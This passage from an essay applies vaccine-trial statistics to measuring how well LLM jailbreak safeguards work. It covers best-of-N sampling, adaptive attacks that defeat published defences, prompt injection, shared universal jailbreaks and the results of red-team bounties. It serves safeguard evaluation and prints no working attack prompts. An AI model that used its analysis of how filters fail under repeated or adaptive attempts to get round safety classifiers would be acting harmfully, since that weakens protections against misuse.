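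Whether a safeguard is leaky can also depend on the attack. A filter that always classifies the same text the same way is all-or-none against an attacker who keeps resending the same prompt. If the attacker rewords the prompt each time, the filter classifies each version separately, and its protection becomes leaky. A model that never learned the relevant facts would presumably be close to all-or-none against both attacks.

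The safeguard with the higher efficacy can change as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a leaky safeguard cuts the success rate per attempt from 10% to 0.5%, and an all-or-none safeguard blocks 80% of requests on every attempt. At one attempt, the leaky safeguard has the higher efficacy, 95% against 80%. Its efficacy drops below the other's at about 45 attempts, and by 100 attempts it has let through 39% of requests, compared with 20% for the all-or-none safeguard.

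### Requests that are not equally hard

The cumulative hazard version is constant only because every request in the example is equally easy to break. Real requests vary in how easy they are to break, just as people vary in their risk of infection. In *Clinical trials* (2016), Gomes, Gordon and Lalloo compare trials of vaccines against tuberculosis, rotavirus and malaria in different countries. Measured efficacy tended to be lower where the disease was more common. A leaky vaccine can't explain this if everyone has the same risk, because its efficacy by incidence rate should then be the same everywhere.

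Gomes and colleagues attribute the trend to differences in how likely people are to be infected. Those at highest risk fall ill first, leaving people at lower risk. This happens faster in the control group, so its rate of new cases drops faster and the vaccine looks less effective, even though it still blocks the same share of exposures. The effect is larger when there is more infection. Over calendar time, the same process can look like a vaccine wearing off. Gomes and colleagues propose fitting a model with one number for the protection per exposure and another for the variation in risk. They accept that immune responses may also differ from place to place and that more research is needed to establish how much of the trend their model explains.

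The distortion can be mild or severe. Edlefsen considers a leaky vaccine that halves the risk per exposure in a population where 5% of people are at high risk. When high-risk people become infected about 11 times as fast as the others, efficacy by hazard falls from 50% to about 47% by the end of the trial. When they become infected 75 times as fast, it falls to about 22%.

For jailbreaks, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success per attempt, $p$. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The case $\alpha = 1$ is easy to work out by hand. The density is then $\beta(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, and the average chance of success on one attempt is $1/(1+\beta)$. A request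 with chance $p$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the share of all requests that survive is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,\beta(1-p)^{\beta-1}\,dp = \frac{\beta}{N+\beta}$$

and therefore

$$ASR_N = \frac{N}{N+\beta}$$

Take $\beta = 9$ for the unguarded arm and $\beta = 99$ for the guarded arm. The averages are again 10% and 1% for one attempt. Safeguard efficacy is

$$1 - \frac{N/(N+99)}{N/(N+9)} = \frac{90}{N+99}$$

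| Attempts per request | Unguarded ASR | Guarded ASR | Safeguard efficacy | Efficacy by cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 9% | 83% | 87% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% | 45% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 8% | 49% |

Efficacy by cumulative hazard now falls as well, though more slowly. The safeguard in this example could be an ordinary leaky one that cuts the hazard of every request to one eleventh, a reduction of about 91%, because that turns the $\beta = 9$ distribution into exactly the $\beta = 99$ distribution. Its protection of each request never changes. But after 100 attempts, mostly hard requests are left in the unguarded arm, and the next attempt breaks about 1 in 110 of them. The guarded arm still has many of the easier requests, and the next attempt breaks about 1 in 200 of the remaining requests there. Comparing only these two rates would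 give an efficacy of 45%.

Fay and colleagues note that a ratio that stays steady over time can hint at the kind of protection, but neither the cumulative incidence ratio nor the incidence rate ratio stays steady for the leaky safeguard in the beta example. Variation between requests is enough to make both efficacy figures fall, so a developer can't conclude from the fall alone that the safeguard wears out under pressure.

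An all-or-none safeguard would still have 90% efficacy at every budget in this example, as long as the requests it blocks are as hard to jailbreak, on average, as the ones it doesn't. If it mostly blocks hard requests, it will have little efficacy at small budgets, because attacks on those requests would have failed anyway, and more at large budgets.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

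A thousand attempts on each request in both arms is a lot of testing. Feng and colleagues ask whether a much smaller test can predict the result. Their general formula is

$$ASR_N = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where $\Gamma$, the gamma function, extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives back $N/(N+\beta)$. For large $N$, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. Halving that share takes twice as many attempts if $\alpha$ is 1, and four times as many if $\alpha$ is 0.5. (One sentence in the paper has it that a small $\alpha$ makes risk grow quickly, but the formula gives the opposite.)

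The method that worked best makes $n$ attempts on each request, estimates $\alpha$ from the number of successes on each, and then projects forward from the ASR already observed:

$$ASR_N \approx 1 - (1 - ASR_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If attacks have broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 84%.

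Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The largest error was about 6 points, and nine of the 12 predictions were too low.

A simpler method, tested for comparison, treats the observed success rate of each request as exact, and its predictions missed by 12.04 points on average. Its weakness is that it predicts a request will never break if 100 attempts have all failed. In one combination it predicted an ASR of 67% when the real one was 89%. In another, both methods predicted the ASR at 50 attempts from only ten attempts per request. The simpler method gave 71% and the beta method gave 93.05%, while the true value was 93.3%.

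These results are impressive, but they don't yet show that the method can predict efficacy. None of the 12 combinations compares a model with and without an added safeguard, and in all of them attacks broke at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts. A strong safeguard might leave only a few successes for estimating $\alpha$. The beta distribution also gives every request some chance of breaking, so it predicts that the ASR will eventually reach 100%. That would be wrong for an all-or-none safeguard, whose ASR levels off below 100%.

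The values 1, 9 and 99 were also chosen only for convenience. Feng and colleagues usually found $\alpha$ below 1 and $\beta$ below 2, meaning that many requests are almost impossible to break and a fair number break easily. The ASR then starts high and climbs slowly.

### Asking the same question again

An attacker can succeed more often just by making more attempts, without a better method. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a comparison between a method with 392 responses per request and a method with one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%.

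They also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, by now an old model. Earlier researchers had reported an ASR of 0.31 for these requests with one response each. When they sampled 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes the model's choice of words very random, the ASR was 0.83. The earlier researchers had also tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 tries per request. The best method reached 0.88, and most were below 0.6. The judges differed, and some of the 160 requests were harmless, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. They still make it doubtful that most of those methods worked better than asking repeatedly.

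Another of their experiments shows why the average success rate isn't enough. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of settings. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the ASR for the best of 49 responses rose steadily with randomness. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is enough when there are 49 tries. In the extreme case where 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR is 20% for any number of attempts. If all 100 instead succeed a fifth of the time, the ASR is 20% for one attempt and almost 100% for 49. A safeguard could change a model from one of these patterns to the other, and a one-attempt test would find no effect.

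Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 responses to each of 50 unmodified requests, also on a Llama 2 model but at a default level of randomness. With one response per request, none of the 50 succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100, the ASR was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One researcher read the responses and put the ASR at about 42%, using a standard the team describes as subjective. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, which would make it a leaky safeguard.

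Some of the rise may be due to the judge's false positives, which accumulate over repeated attempts. If each response had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly scored as a success, even a perfect safeguard would have the same ASRs as the leaky safeguard in the first table. Before concluding that protection is leaky, a developer should have people read the responses that were scored as successes on late attempts.

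The two arms also need the same number of attempts. With 10 attempts in the unguarded arm, the simple leaky safeguard would have an efficacy of 98% if the guarded arm had one attempt and 3% if it had 100.

It is reasonable not to fix the number of attempts when a safeguard works partly by limiting them, for example by suspending an account after repeated harmful prompts. If suspension stops attackers after 10 attempts when they would otherwise have made 100, the efficacy is $1 - 0.096/1.00$, or about 90%, compared with 37% when both arms get 100 attempts. In such a test, attackers in both arms must have the same amount of time or money, and the developer should report the number of attempts they made as one of the test's results.

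### Time to the first jailbreak

If a red team records the attempt on which each request first succeeds, the data look like the times to first illness in a vaccine trial. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) analyse jailbreaks this way in *Helpful to a Fault*. They tested AI agents, models that can use software tools, on 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each version, each a conversation of up to ten turns. Their unit of time is therefore a whole strategy rather than a single message.

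Let $S$ be the number of the first strategy that works. The survival function is the probability that $S > s$, that is, that the agent resists the first $s$ strategies. The discovery function, $Dis(s)$, is one minus the survival function and gives the ASR within $s$ strategies. A steep discovery curve means that jailbreaks are found early.

Tasks that none of the ten strategies breaks are censored, meaning that the first success would have come after the observations stopped, if at all. Talokar and colleagues estimate the curves using the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard method for censored data. When every request gets its full budget, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of requests broken so far. The method is more useful when testing stops early on some requests, perhaps because the money ran out, since it uses each request for as long as it was under attack. It assumes that stopping was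 unrelated to how hard the request was to break.

To summarise a curve in one number they add up its heights:

$$RMJD = \sum_{s=1}^{S_{\max}} Dis(s)$$

RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of strategies allowed. With $S_{\max} = 10$, the RMJD is 10 if every request succeeds on the first strategy and 1 if every request succeeds only on the tenth, although the final ASR is 100% in both cases.

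Talokar and colleagues use RMJD to compare models, but one minus the ratio of two RMJDs would be another kind of efficacy. For the simple leaky safeguard over 100 attempts, the RMJDs are 91.0 without it and 37.2 with it, which gives 59%. This is higher than the 37% from the final ASRs because RMJD also falls when the safeguard delays a jailbreak without preventing it. This efficacy still depends on where the test stops, and would be 87% over ten attempts.

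Talokar and colleagues also fit a Cox model that compares each task only with itself, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the hazard ratio. They use it mainly to compare languages, but it could also compare a guarded arm with an unguarded one. For one language model, attacks in Telugu had a hazard between 26% and 56% lower than attacks in English. For the defences they tested, however, they report the percentage fall in a graded score of how much of the harmful task the agent completed. On one model in English, the score fell by 38.9% with a safety instruction in the system prompt and by 3.8% with a filter. Both figures are for five strategies, and either could be quite different with fifty.

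### What counts as an attempt

An attempt can be a message, a conversation or a long automated search, so 100 attempts in one study may not be equivalent to 100 in another. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting target calls, which are the responses an attack gets from the model under test. Every attack that works from outside the model has to make these calls, and anyone can count them. Providers also restrict them through rate limits and account suspensions. The main alternative is to measure computation, but outsiders can't do that for a commercial model.

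In one comparison, 11 published attacks each had a budget of up to 100 calls per request and stopped at the first success. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an attack that uses a second model to search for better prompts had a success rate of 60.5% within five calls, against 43.5% for an attack that keeps trying random variations. Within 100 calls, the random-variation attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini at 15 attempts. Efficacy at five calls may therefore measure protection against a different leading attack than efficacy at 100.

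He et al. count calls to the attacker's own model separately from calls to the target. The attack that needed the fewest target calls, 3.9 per request on average, made many calls to its own model to prepare each prompt. These extra calls matter less when comparing two arms under the same attack, but they affect how realistic a budget is.

A filter may block a prompt before the model generates anything. The developer should still count the blocked prompt as an attempt. Otherwise attackers in the guarded arm would get extra attempts, and the safeguard would look less effective than it is.

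The protocol also reports the average number of target calls per request, counting up to the first success or the end of the budget. This is the equivalent of person-time at risk, so dividing the ASR by it gives a rate of success per call, and efficacy by incidence rate follows. For the simple leaky safeguard with 100 calls allowed, the unguarded arm averages 10.0 calls and the guarded arm 63.4:

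$$VE_{IR} = 1 - \frac{0.634/63.4}{1.00/10.0} = 90\%$$

That is the efficacy per attempt, recovered from a test in which the ordinary figure was 37%. With the variation between requests in the beta example, this method would give 82% at 100 calls, compared with 45% for safeguard efficacy and 72% by cumulative hazard. The problem still affects it, but it is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to know how much a safeguard resists each attempt.

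### Reporting the whole curve

It is safest to publish the ASR for both arms at every budget up to the largest one tested, along with the efficacy at each budget. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend curves of success against budget, to distinguish a low risk per attempt from real resistance to repeated attempts. A logarithmic scale for $N$ helps, because the step from 1 attempt to 10 often matters as much as the step from 100 to 1,000.

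If the red team makes a fixed number of attempts on each request, without stopping at a success, it can estimate the whole curve more precisely. Suppose $c$ of $n$ attempts on a request succeed. The chance that a random selection of $N$ of them includes a success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{N}\bigg/\binom{n}{N}$$

Feng and colleagues mention this formula, which comes from tests of code-writing models. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in a budget of 10 attempts is 19%. Averaging this chance over all requests gives the ASR at that budget. The formula applies only when $N$ is no larger than $n$ and the order of the attempts doesn't matter, so it is unsuitable for attacks that build on earlier replies.

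Extra attempts also narrow the confidence interval. With 200 requests and the simple leaky safeguard, one attempt per request would typically produce 20 successes in the unguarded arm and 2 in the guarded arm. The efficacy would be 90%, with an interval of about 58% to 98% under the log-scale formula for independent arms. With up to ten attempts per request, the counts would be about 130 and 19, and the efficacy would be about 85%, with an interval of about 77% to 91%.

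A developer who has room for only one figure should include the number of attempts, as in "85% within 10 attempts", and choose that number before the test based on how many attempts a real attacker could make. Once the unguarded ASR is close to 100%, the efficacy is about 100% minus the guarded ASR, so it is clearer to report the guarded ASR itself. For example, at 100 attempts, the leaky safeguard let through 63% of the requests.

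## Accounting for attackers who adapt and share jailbreaks

An attempt budget limits only how often attackers can try. Real attackers also change their approach after refusals and share jailbreaks that work. Researchers running a blinded vaccine trial assume that nothing comparable happens among participants.

### Two assumptions of a blinded trial

Janvin and Stensrud (2024), in *Quantification of Vaccine Waning as a Challenge Effect*, state two assumptions, one of which is that vaccination does not change a person's exposure to the infection. That is, $E^1 = E^0$, where $E^1$ records whether someone would be exposed to the virus after receiving the vaccine, and $E^0$ whether they would be after receiving the placebo. Blinding makes this plausible at first, because people who don't know which injection they had have no reason to behave differently. It becomes less plausible later, because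 people who have had COVID-19 may change their habits, and more people in the placebo group will have had it.

The other assumption is no interference, meaning that one participant's outcome does not depend on whether another had the vaccine. This is untrue of whole populations, since people who never catch a disease can't pass it on. It is close enough to true in a trial because the participants live among a much larger population and rarely infect each other.

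Red teaming breaks the first assumption as soon as the model refuses, because the attacker sees the refusal and will try something else. An attacker who gets an answer has no reason to switch, so the two arms soon face different attacks.

Red teaming breaks the second assumption because jailbreaks are easy to copy. Suppose 200 people each spend a month attacking a model alone, with a 20% chance of finding a working jailbreak without the safeguard and a 1% chance with it. Efficacy is 95%, and about two of the 200 get past the safeguard. If the first person to succeed instead posts the method online, everyone can use it. The chance that at least one of the 200 beats the safeguard, and so all of them can, is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. Without the safeguard, somebody is practically certain to succeed. Efficacy therefore drops to 13%, even though each person's chance of finding a jailbreak alone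 hasn't changed.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a test. A red-teamer who finds a method that works on one request will use it on the next, so the outcomes of different requests are linked even if the requests have nothing in common.

### Efficacy against each type of attack

Vaccine researchers already have a way to handle exposure that comes in several kinds, because many pathogens have strains. Edlefsen defines strain-specific efficacy per exposure. If $\phi_{ps}$ is the chance that one exposure to strain $s$ infects a placebo recipient, and $\phi_{vs}$ the chance that it infects a vaccine recipient, then

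$$VE_s = 1 - \frac{\phi_{vs}}{\phi_{ps}}$$

A sieve effect is any difference in this figure between strains, and sieve analysis looks for one by comparing the strains that infected each group. Suppose two groups of equal size have these cases:

| | Strain A | Strain B |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo group | 400 | 200 |
| Vaccine group | 20 | 100 |

Strain B caused a third of the cases in the placebo group (200 of 600) but five-sixths of the cases in the vaccine group (100 of 120). Strain A caused the rest. The odds ratio is $(100/20)/(200/400)$, or 10, which suggests that the fraction of risk remaining after vaccination is ten times as high for B as for A. Efficacy is 95% against A and 50% against B, so 5% of the risk from A remains, compared with 50% of the risk from B.

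These could also be jailbreak counts. Suppose a red team makes one attempt of type A and one of type B on each of 500 requests in each arm. The safeguard cuts the ASR from 80% to 4% for type A, and from 40% to 20% for type B. If attackers use the two types in different proportions, the overall efficacy changes:

| Share of attacks that are type B | Unguarded ASR | Guarded ASR | Overall efficacy |
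|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 4% | 95% |
| 10% | 76% | 5.6% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 12% | 80% |
| 90% | 44% | 18.4% | 58% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

The safeguard is the same in every row. Overall efficacy is an average of the type-specific figures, weighted by each type's share of the successes in the unguarded arm. With equal numbers of attacks, type A accounts for two-thirds of those successes, so the average is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 95 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 50$, or 80%. If a developer publishes the type-specific figures, readers can work out the overall efficacy for whatever mix they expect.

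Sieve analysis can mislead in a vaccine trial. Edlefsen shows that if a vaccine is leaky and people differ in risk, high-risk people make up a larger share of the vaccinated cases than of the placebo cases. If high-risk people also tend to meet different strains, as may happen with HIV, the mix of strains will differ between the groups even when the vaccine works equally well against all of them. In earlier simulations, the bias was only a few percentage points unless a substantial share of the placebo group became infected. The bias could be larger for jailbreaks, where the unguarded ASR is often high.

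A red team can avoid the problem by trying every type of attack on every request in both arms. Defining the types is harder. Biologists can tell strains apart by their genes, but jailbreak researchers have to invent their categories, and the next successful attack may not fit any of them.

### Reporting a range of settings

One attack method can behave like several strains, because its success depends on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, recommends reporting the ASR for every setting tested, along with the best, the mean and the union coverage. It also proposes a variant sensitivity measure:

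$$VSM = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A value of 0 means that all the settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best is far above the average. For one attack with 36 combinations of settings, Maple and colleagues found values between 0.80 and 0.86 on three small open-weight models. They did not compare a model with and without a safeguard, but two of their models can stand in for the arms to show how the arithmetic works:

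| | Best setting | Mean of 36 settings | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (as if unguarded) | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (as if guarded) | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |
| Efficacy | 79% | 83% | 57% |

Maple and colleagues consider the objection that the best ASR is the right figure to report because it is what an attacker can achieve. They reply that union coverage can be even higher. That is right, but the union also allows 36 attempts per request instead of one, and the extra attempts probably account for some of the difference.

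The mean is harder to defend because 15 of the 36 combinations never worked on Mistral-7B, and an attacker would soon stop using them. Adding more useless settings to the test would lower the mean without making anyone safer. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to report the distribution of settings behind the mean, which is equivalent to reporting the mix of strains in a vaccine trial.

### Replaying old attacks and writing new ones

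A developer can compare the two arms with a replay or a fresh test. In a replay, the developer collects one set of attack prompts and sends all of them to each arm. In a fresh test, attackers write their own prompts as they go, with the same time and resources against each arm.

A replay makes exposure equal, so it estimates how much the safeguard reduces the success of the replayed attacks. It takes few resources and is easy to repeat. A fresh test estimates how much of that reduction remains after attackers have responded to the safeguard.

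In the two-type example, efficacy ranges from 50% to 95%, depending on which prompts are tested and how. Attackers who practise on the unguarded model will settle on type A, which works on 80% of requests. Replaying their prompts against the safeguard gives an ASR of 4%, so efficacy is 95%. Attackers who face the safeguard from the start will settle on type B, which gets through on 20% of requests. A fresh test therefore compares 20% with 80%, which gives an efficacy of 75%. Replaying the type B prompts in both arms would give 50%.

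Replaying prompts from attacks on the unguarded model usually overstates the safeguard's efficacy, because those attackers weren't looking for the safeguard's weaknesses. Discarding prompts that fail on an unguarded model, as Sharma and colleagues did for their automated test, increases the overstatement, though they also included some attacks designed to get around classifiers. Prompts written against a guarded model, like those from their human red-teamers, can make a replay understate efficacy.

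In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. The ASR was above 90% for most of them, although the original papers had reported ASRs near zero for most. If the guarded ASR is above 90%, efficacy can't be more than 10%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Defences with low ASRs against fixed attacks had ASRs of up to 50% against adaptive ones.

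A fresh test can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is if the attackers are poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, describes an attempt to break that defence with an automated attacker that learns from its partial successes. The attacker got no useful signal, so it never improved. The researchers did not count this as evidence that the defence can withstand adaptive attacks, and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

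OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both kinds of test. The fixed prompts come from attacker models that OpenAI told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which OpenAI says is why those models refuse fewer of them. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training. In the other test, attackers adjust their strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives unsafe help in none of $n$ attacks. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so the results compare one model with another rather than a guarded arm with an unguarded one.

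The choice of prompts also affects such comparisons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives refusal rates of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. If every response that isn't a refusal counts as a successful jailbreak, the efficacy of the newer model relative to the older one would be $1 - 8.5/41$, or 79%. If the prompts came from attacks on older models, some of that 79% is due to how OpenAI chose them.

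### What paid red-teamers found

Anthropic has run several fresh tests of its classifiers with human attackers. For the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 actively took part. They used usage logs to estimate the total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

The participants had ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to \$15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all of them. Sharma and colleagues told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, participants could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

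A language model scored each answer against a list of key information that helpful-only models' answers commonly contain. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from a helpful-only model. The standard for success therefore came from the unguarded model's answers, but nobody ran a matching programme of attacks on that model, so the results give a success rate for the guarded model but not an efficacy.

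The participants sent in 113 reports. None had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues also think many of the passing answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted, because some participants gained points with long, rambling answers.

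One report did seem to contain answers to everything, but a bug had let through some text after the output classifier flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is reasonable for judging the classifiers themselves. But users would have encountered the bug too, so under the intention-to-treat rule it should count against the system.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems using eight questions and the same half-score rule. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

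| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system, with a first check inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

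Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The third system's figure is zero, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Vulnerabilities per million queries are similar to cases per thousand person-years, so they can go into the efficacy formula. The final system has an efficacy of 73% relative to the first. But testers found only one vulnerability in the final system and 13 in the first, so the log-scale formula gives a wide interval, from about −106% to 96%. The tests also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, raised the top reward to \$35,000 and gave red-teamers the old questions for practice. The systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham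 and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

### Universal jailbreaks as outbreaks

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, in effect removing the model's safeguards. Such a jailbreak is more like an outbreak than a single case of disease. One contaminated well can make a whole town ill, and counting each patient as a separate event would hide their common cause. Likewise, one universal jailbreak can make most of the requests in a test succeed for anyone who has a copy.

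The ASR doesn't show whether an attacker's successes are independent or occur together. Suppose a dangerous project needs detailed answers to ten questions, and two attackers each have an average ASR of 60% per question. The first attacker's successes are independent, so this attacker gets all ten answers only $0.6^{10}$ of the time, or 0.6%. The second has a 60% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and otherwise gets nothing, so this attacker gets all ten answers 60% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a version of the first calculation to argue that their classifiers could make long projects much harder, but they call it illustrative because real steps are not independent or equally difficult.

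For universal jailbreaks, the time needed to find one may be more informative than an ASR. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. The report compares two systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and needed a new attack.

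These figures can support opposite conclusions. Dividing successes by expert time, the second system has an efficacy of about 98% relative to the first. If the outcome is whether the testers found a universal jailbreak at all, its efficacy is zero. (They are different systems with one success each, so neither number says much about a particular safeguard.)

Protection also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

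The hours are how long experts took to find a jailbreak, sometimes with unusual access. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. A novice would probably need far longer to find the same jailbreak, but only minutes to copy it. Automation could also shorten the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

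The damage from a jailbreak, like the damage from an outbreak, depends partly on how quickly someone responds. OpenAI retests its models against the jailbreaks it has already found and runs a round-the-clock team to deal with new ones. It is also working with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Developers can't respond this way once they have released a model's weights, because they no longer control the copies.

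### The average attacker and the worst attack

The ratio can still have a clear meaning if the developer specifies who the attackers are and how hard they try. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for similar precision about harmful requests and the definition of success. For example, a developer might want to know how much a safeguard reduces the share of professional red-teamers who can get six of eight questions answered within 40 hours of working alone. The developer could recruit 200 of them, randomly assign half to each arm, and let them adapt as they like. Their adaptations would then be part of the safeguard's effect rather than a source of bias.

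If red-teamers are allowed to share what they find, the developer has to assign whole groups, not individuals, to each arm of the trial, which then measures efficacy for groups of that size. This efficacy would probably be lower than for people working alone, as in the example of the 200 attackers.

An average like this is useful when each successful jailbreak does its own limited damage. If a safeguard halves the number of phishing emails a model writes, it probably prevents about half the harm from them.

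One objection to the ratio is that the worst attack matters far more than the average one for the gravest harms. Suppose 99 novices and one expert attack a model. All of them succeed without the safeguard, and only the expert succeeds with it. Efficacy is 99%, but the model is still dangerous if the expert wants to build a weapon or publishes the method. Recruiting more novices would raise the efficacy further without making the model any safer. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers should test defences against attackers who know the design and spend considerable resources on beating it.

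Nobody can measure the worst attack, because a red team knows only the best one it has found so far. Someone with more time or better tools may find another, as happened with Anthropic's third system. A developer can honestly report only the effort that failed, such as 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, and who made it. For weapons-related safeguards, that seems more useful than an efficacy figure, even though it is harder to compare between systems.

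### Evidence from real use

To speak of effectiveness, a developer would need to know how often real users succeed with and without the safeguard over the same period.

A developer could measure a safeguard's efficacy by switching it on for a random half of accounts first, but attackers could open new accounts until they got one without the safeguard, then share what they learned. Randomising by whole regions or organisations instead would reduce this problem without removing it. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer might reasonably refuse to leave any account without the safeguard.

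A shadow deployment avoids some of these difficulties. The filter reads real conversations and records what it would have blocked, but doesn't block anything. Users can't react to it because they never see it act, so this is the closest equivalent to a blinded trial. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure can't be used to estimate effectiveness because it doesn't separate real attacks from harmless queries or count the attacks the filter missed.

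To find the missed attacks, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the conversations that the filter didn't flag. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a successful jailbreak, they would need to read about 300,000 to find three. Cases are easier to find in studies of vaccine effectiveness because people who fall ill often go to a doctor, whereas people who jailbreak a model have reason to hide it.

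If the developer then switched the filter on, the number of successful jailbreaks might fall by less than predicted from the shadow deployment, partly because attackers would adapt. Other attackers might give up and use a different company's model, which would lower the developer's count of successful jailbreaks even if the harm still happened.

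## Estimating waning in a vaccine trial

Developers want to know whether a safeguard keeps working after release, and vaccine researchers have been asking the same question about vaccines for longer. If a vaccine's protection fades, people may need a booster, or may do better to get a flu shot just before the season than months earlier. Waning means a fall in the protection itself, but a trial produces only estimates of efficacy, which can fall while the protection stays the same.

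### Efficacy by interval

The usual method divides the follow-up into intervals and calculates an efficacy for each. Someone who falls ill in the first interval drops out of the second, so each later figure compares only people who are still well. With very short intervals, this becomes one minus the ratio of the two groups' hazards at each moment:

$$VE(t) = 1 - \frac{\lambda_1(t)}{\lambda_0(t)}$$

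Many analysts prefer to model efficacy as a smooth curve rather than a series of steps, using a Cox model in which the hazard ratio depends on days since vaccination, $d$, for example as $\exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d)$. If $\beta_1$ is above zero, the ratio rises towards 1 and efficacy falls. In *Can we detect treatment effect waning from time-to-event data?*, Musta and Mooij (2025) argue that it is a mistake to treat a falling $VE(t)$ as waning, and cite studies going back to 1998 that do so.

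Researchers can also track antibodies, but Janvin and Stensrud point out that antibody tests can miss immunity held in memory cells. They prefer to work from cases of disease, and their main example is the longer follow-up of the BNT162b2 trial, with 22,085 people in the vaccine group and 22,080 in the placebo group. Over six months the efficacy was 91.3%, with an interval of 89.0% to 93.2%. It was lower in the later periods:

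| Period | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days after first dose to 2 months after second | 95% | 93% to 97% |
| 2 to 4 months after second dose | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| From 4 months after second dose | 83.7% | 74.7% to 89.9% |

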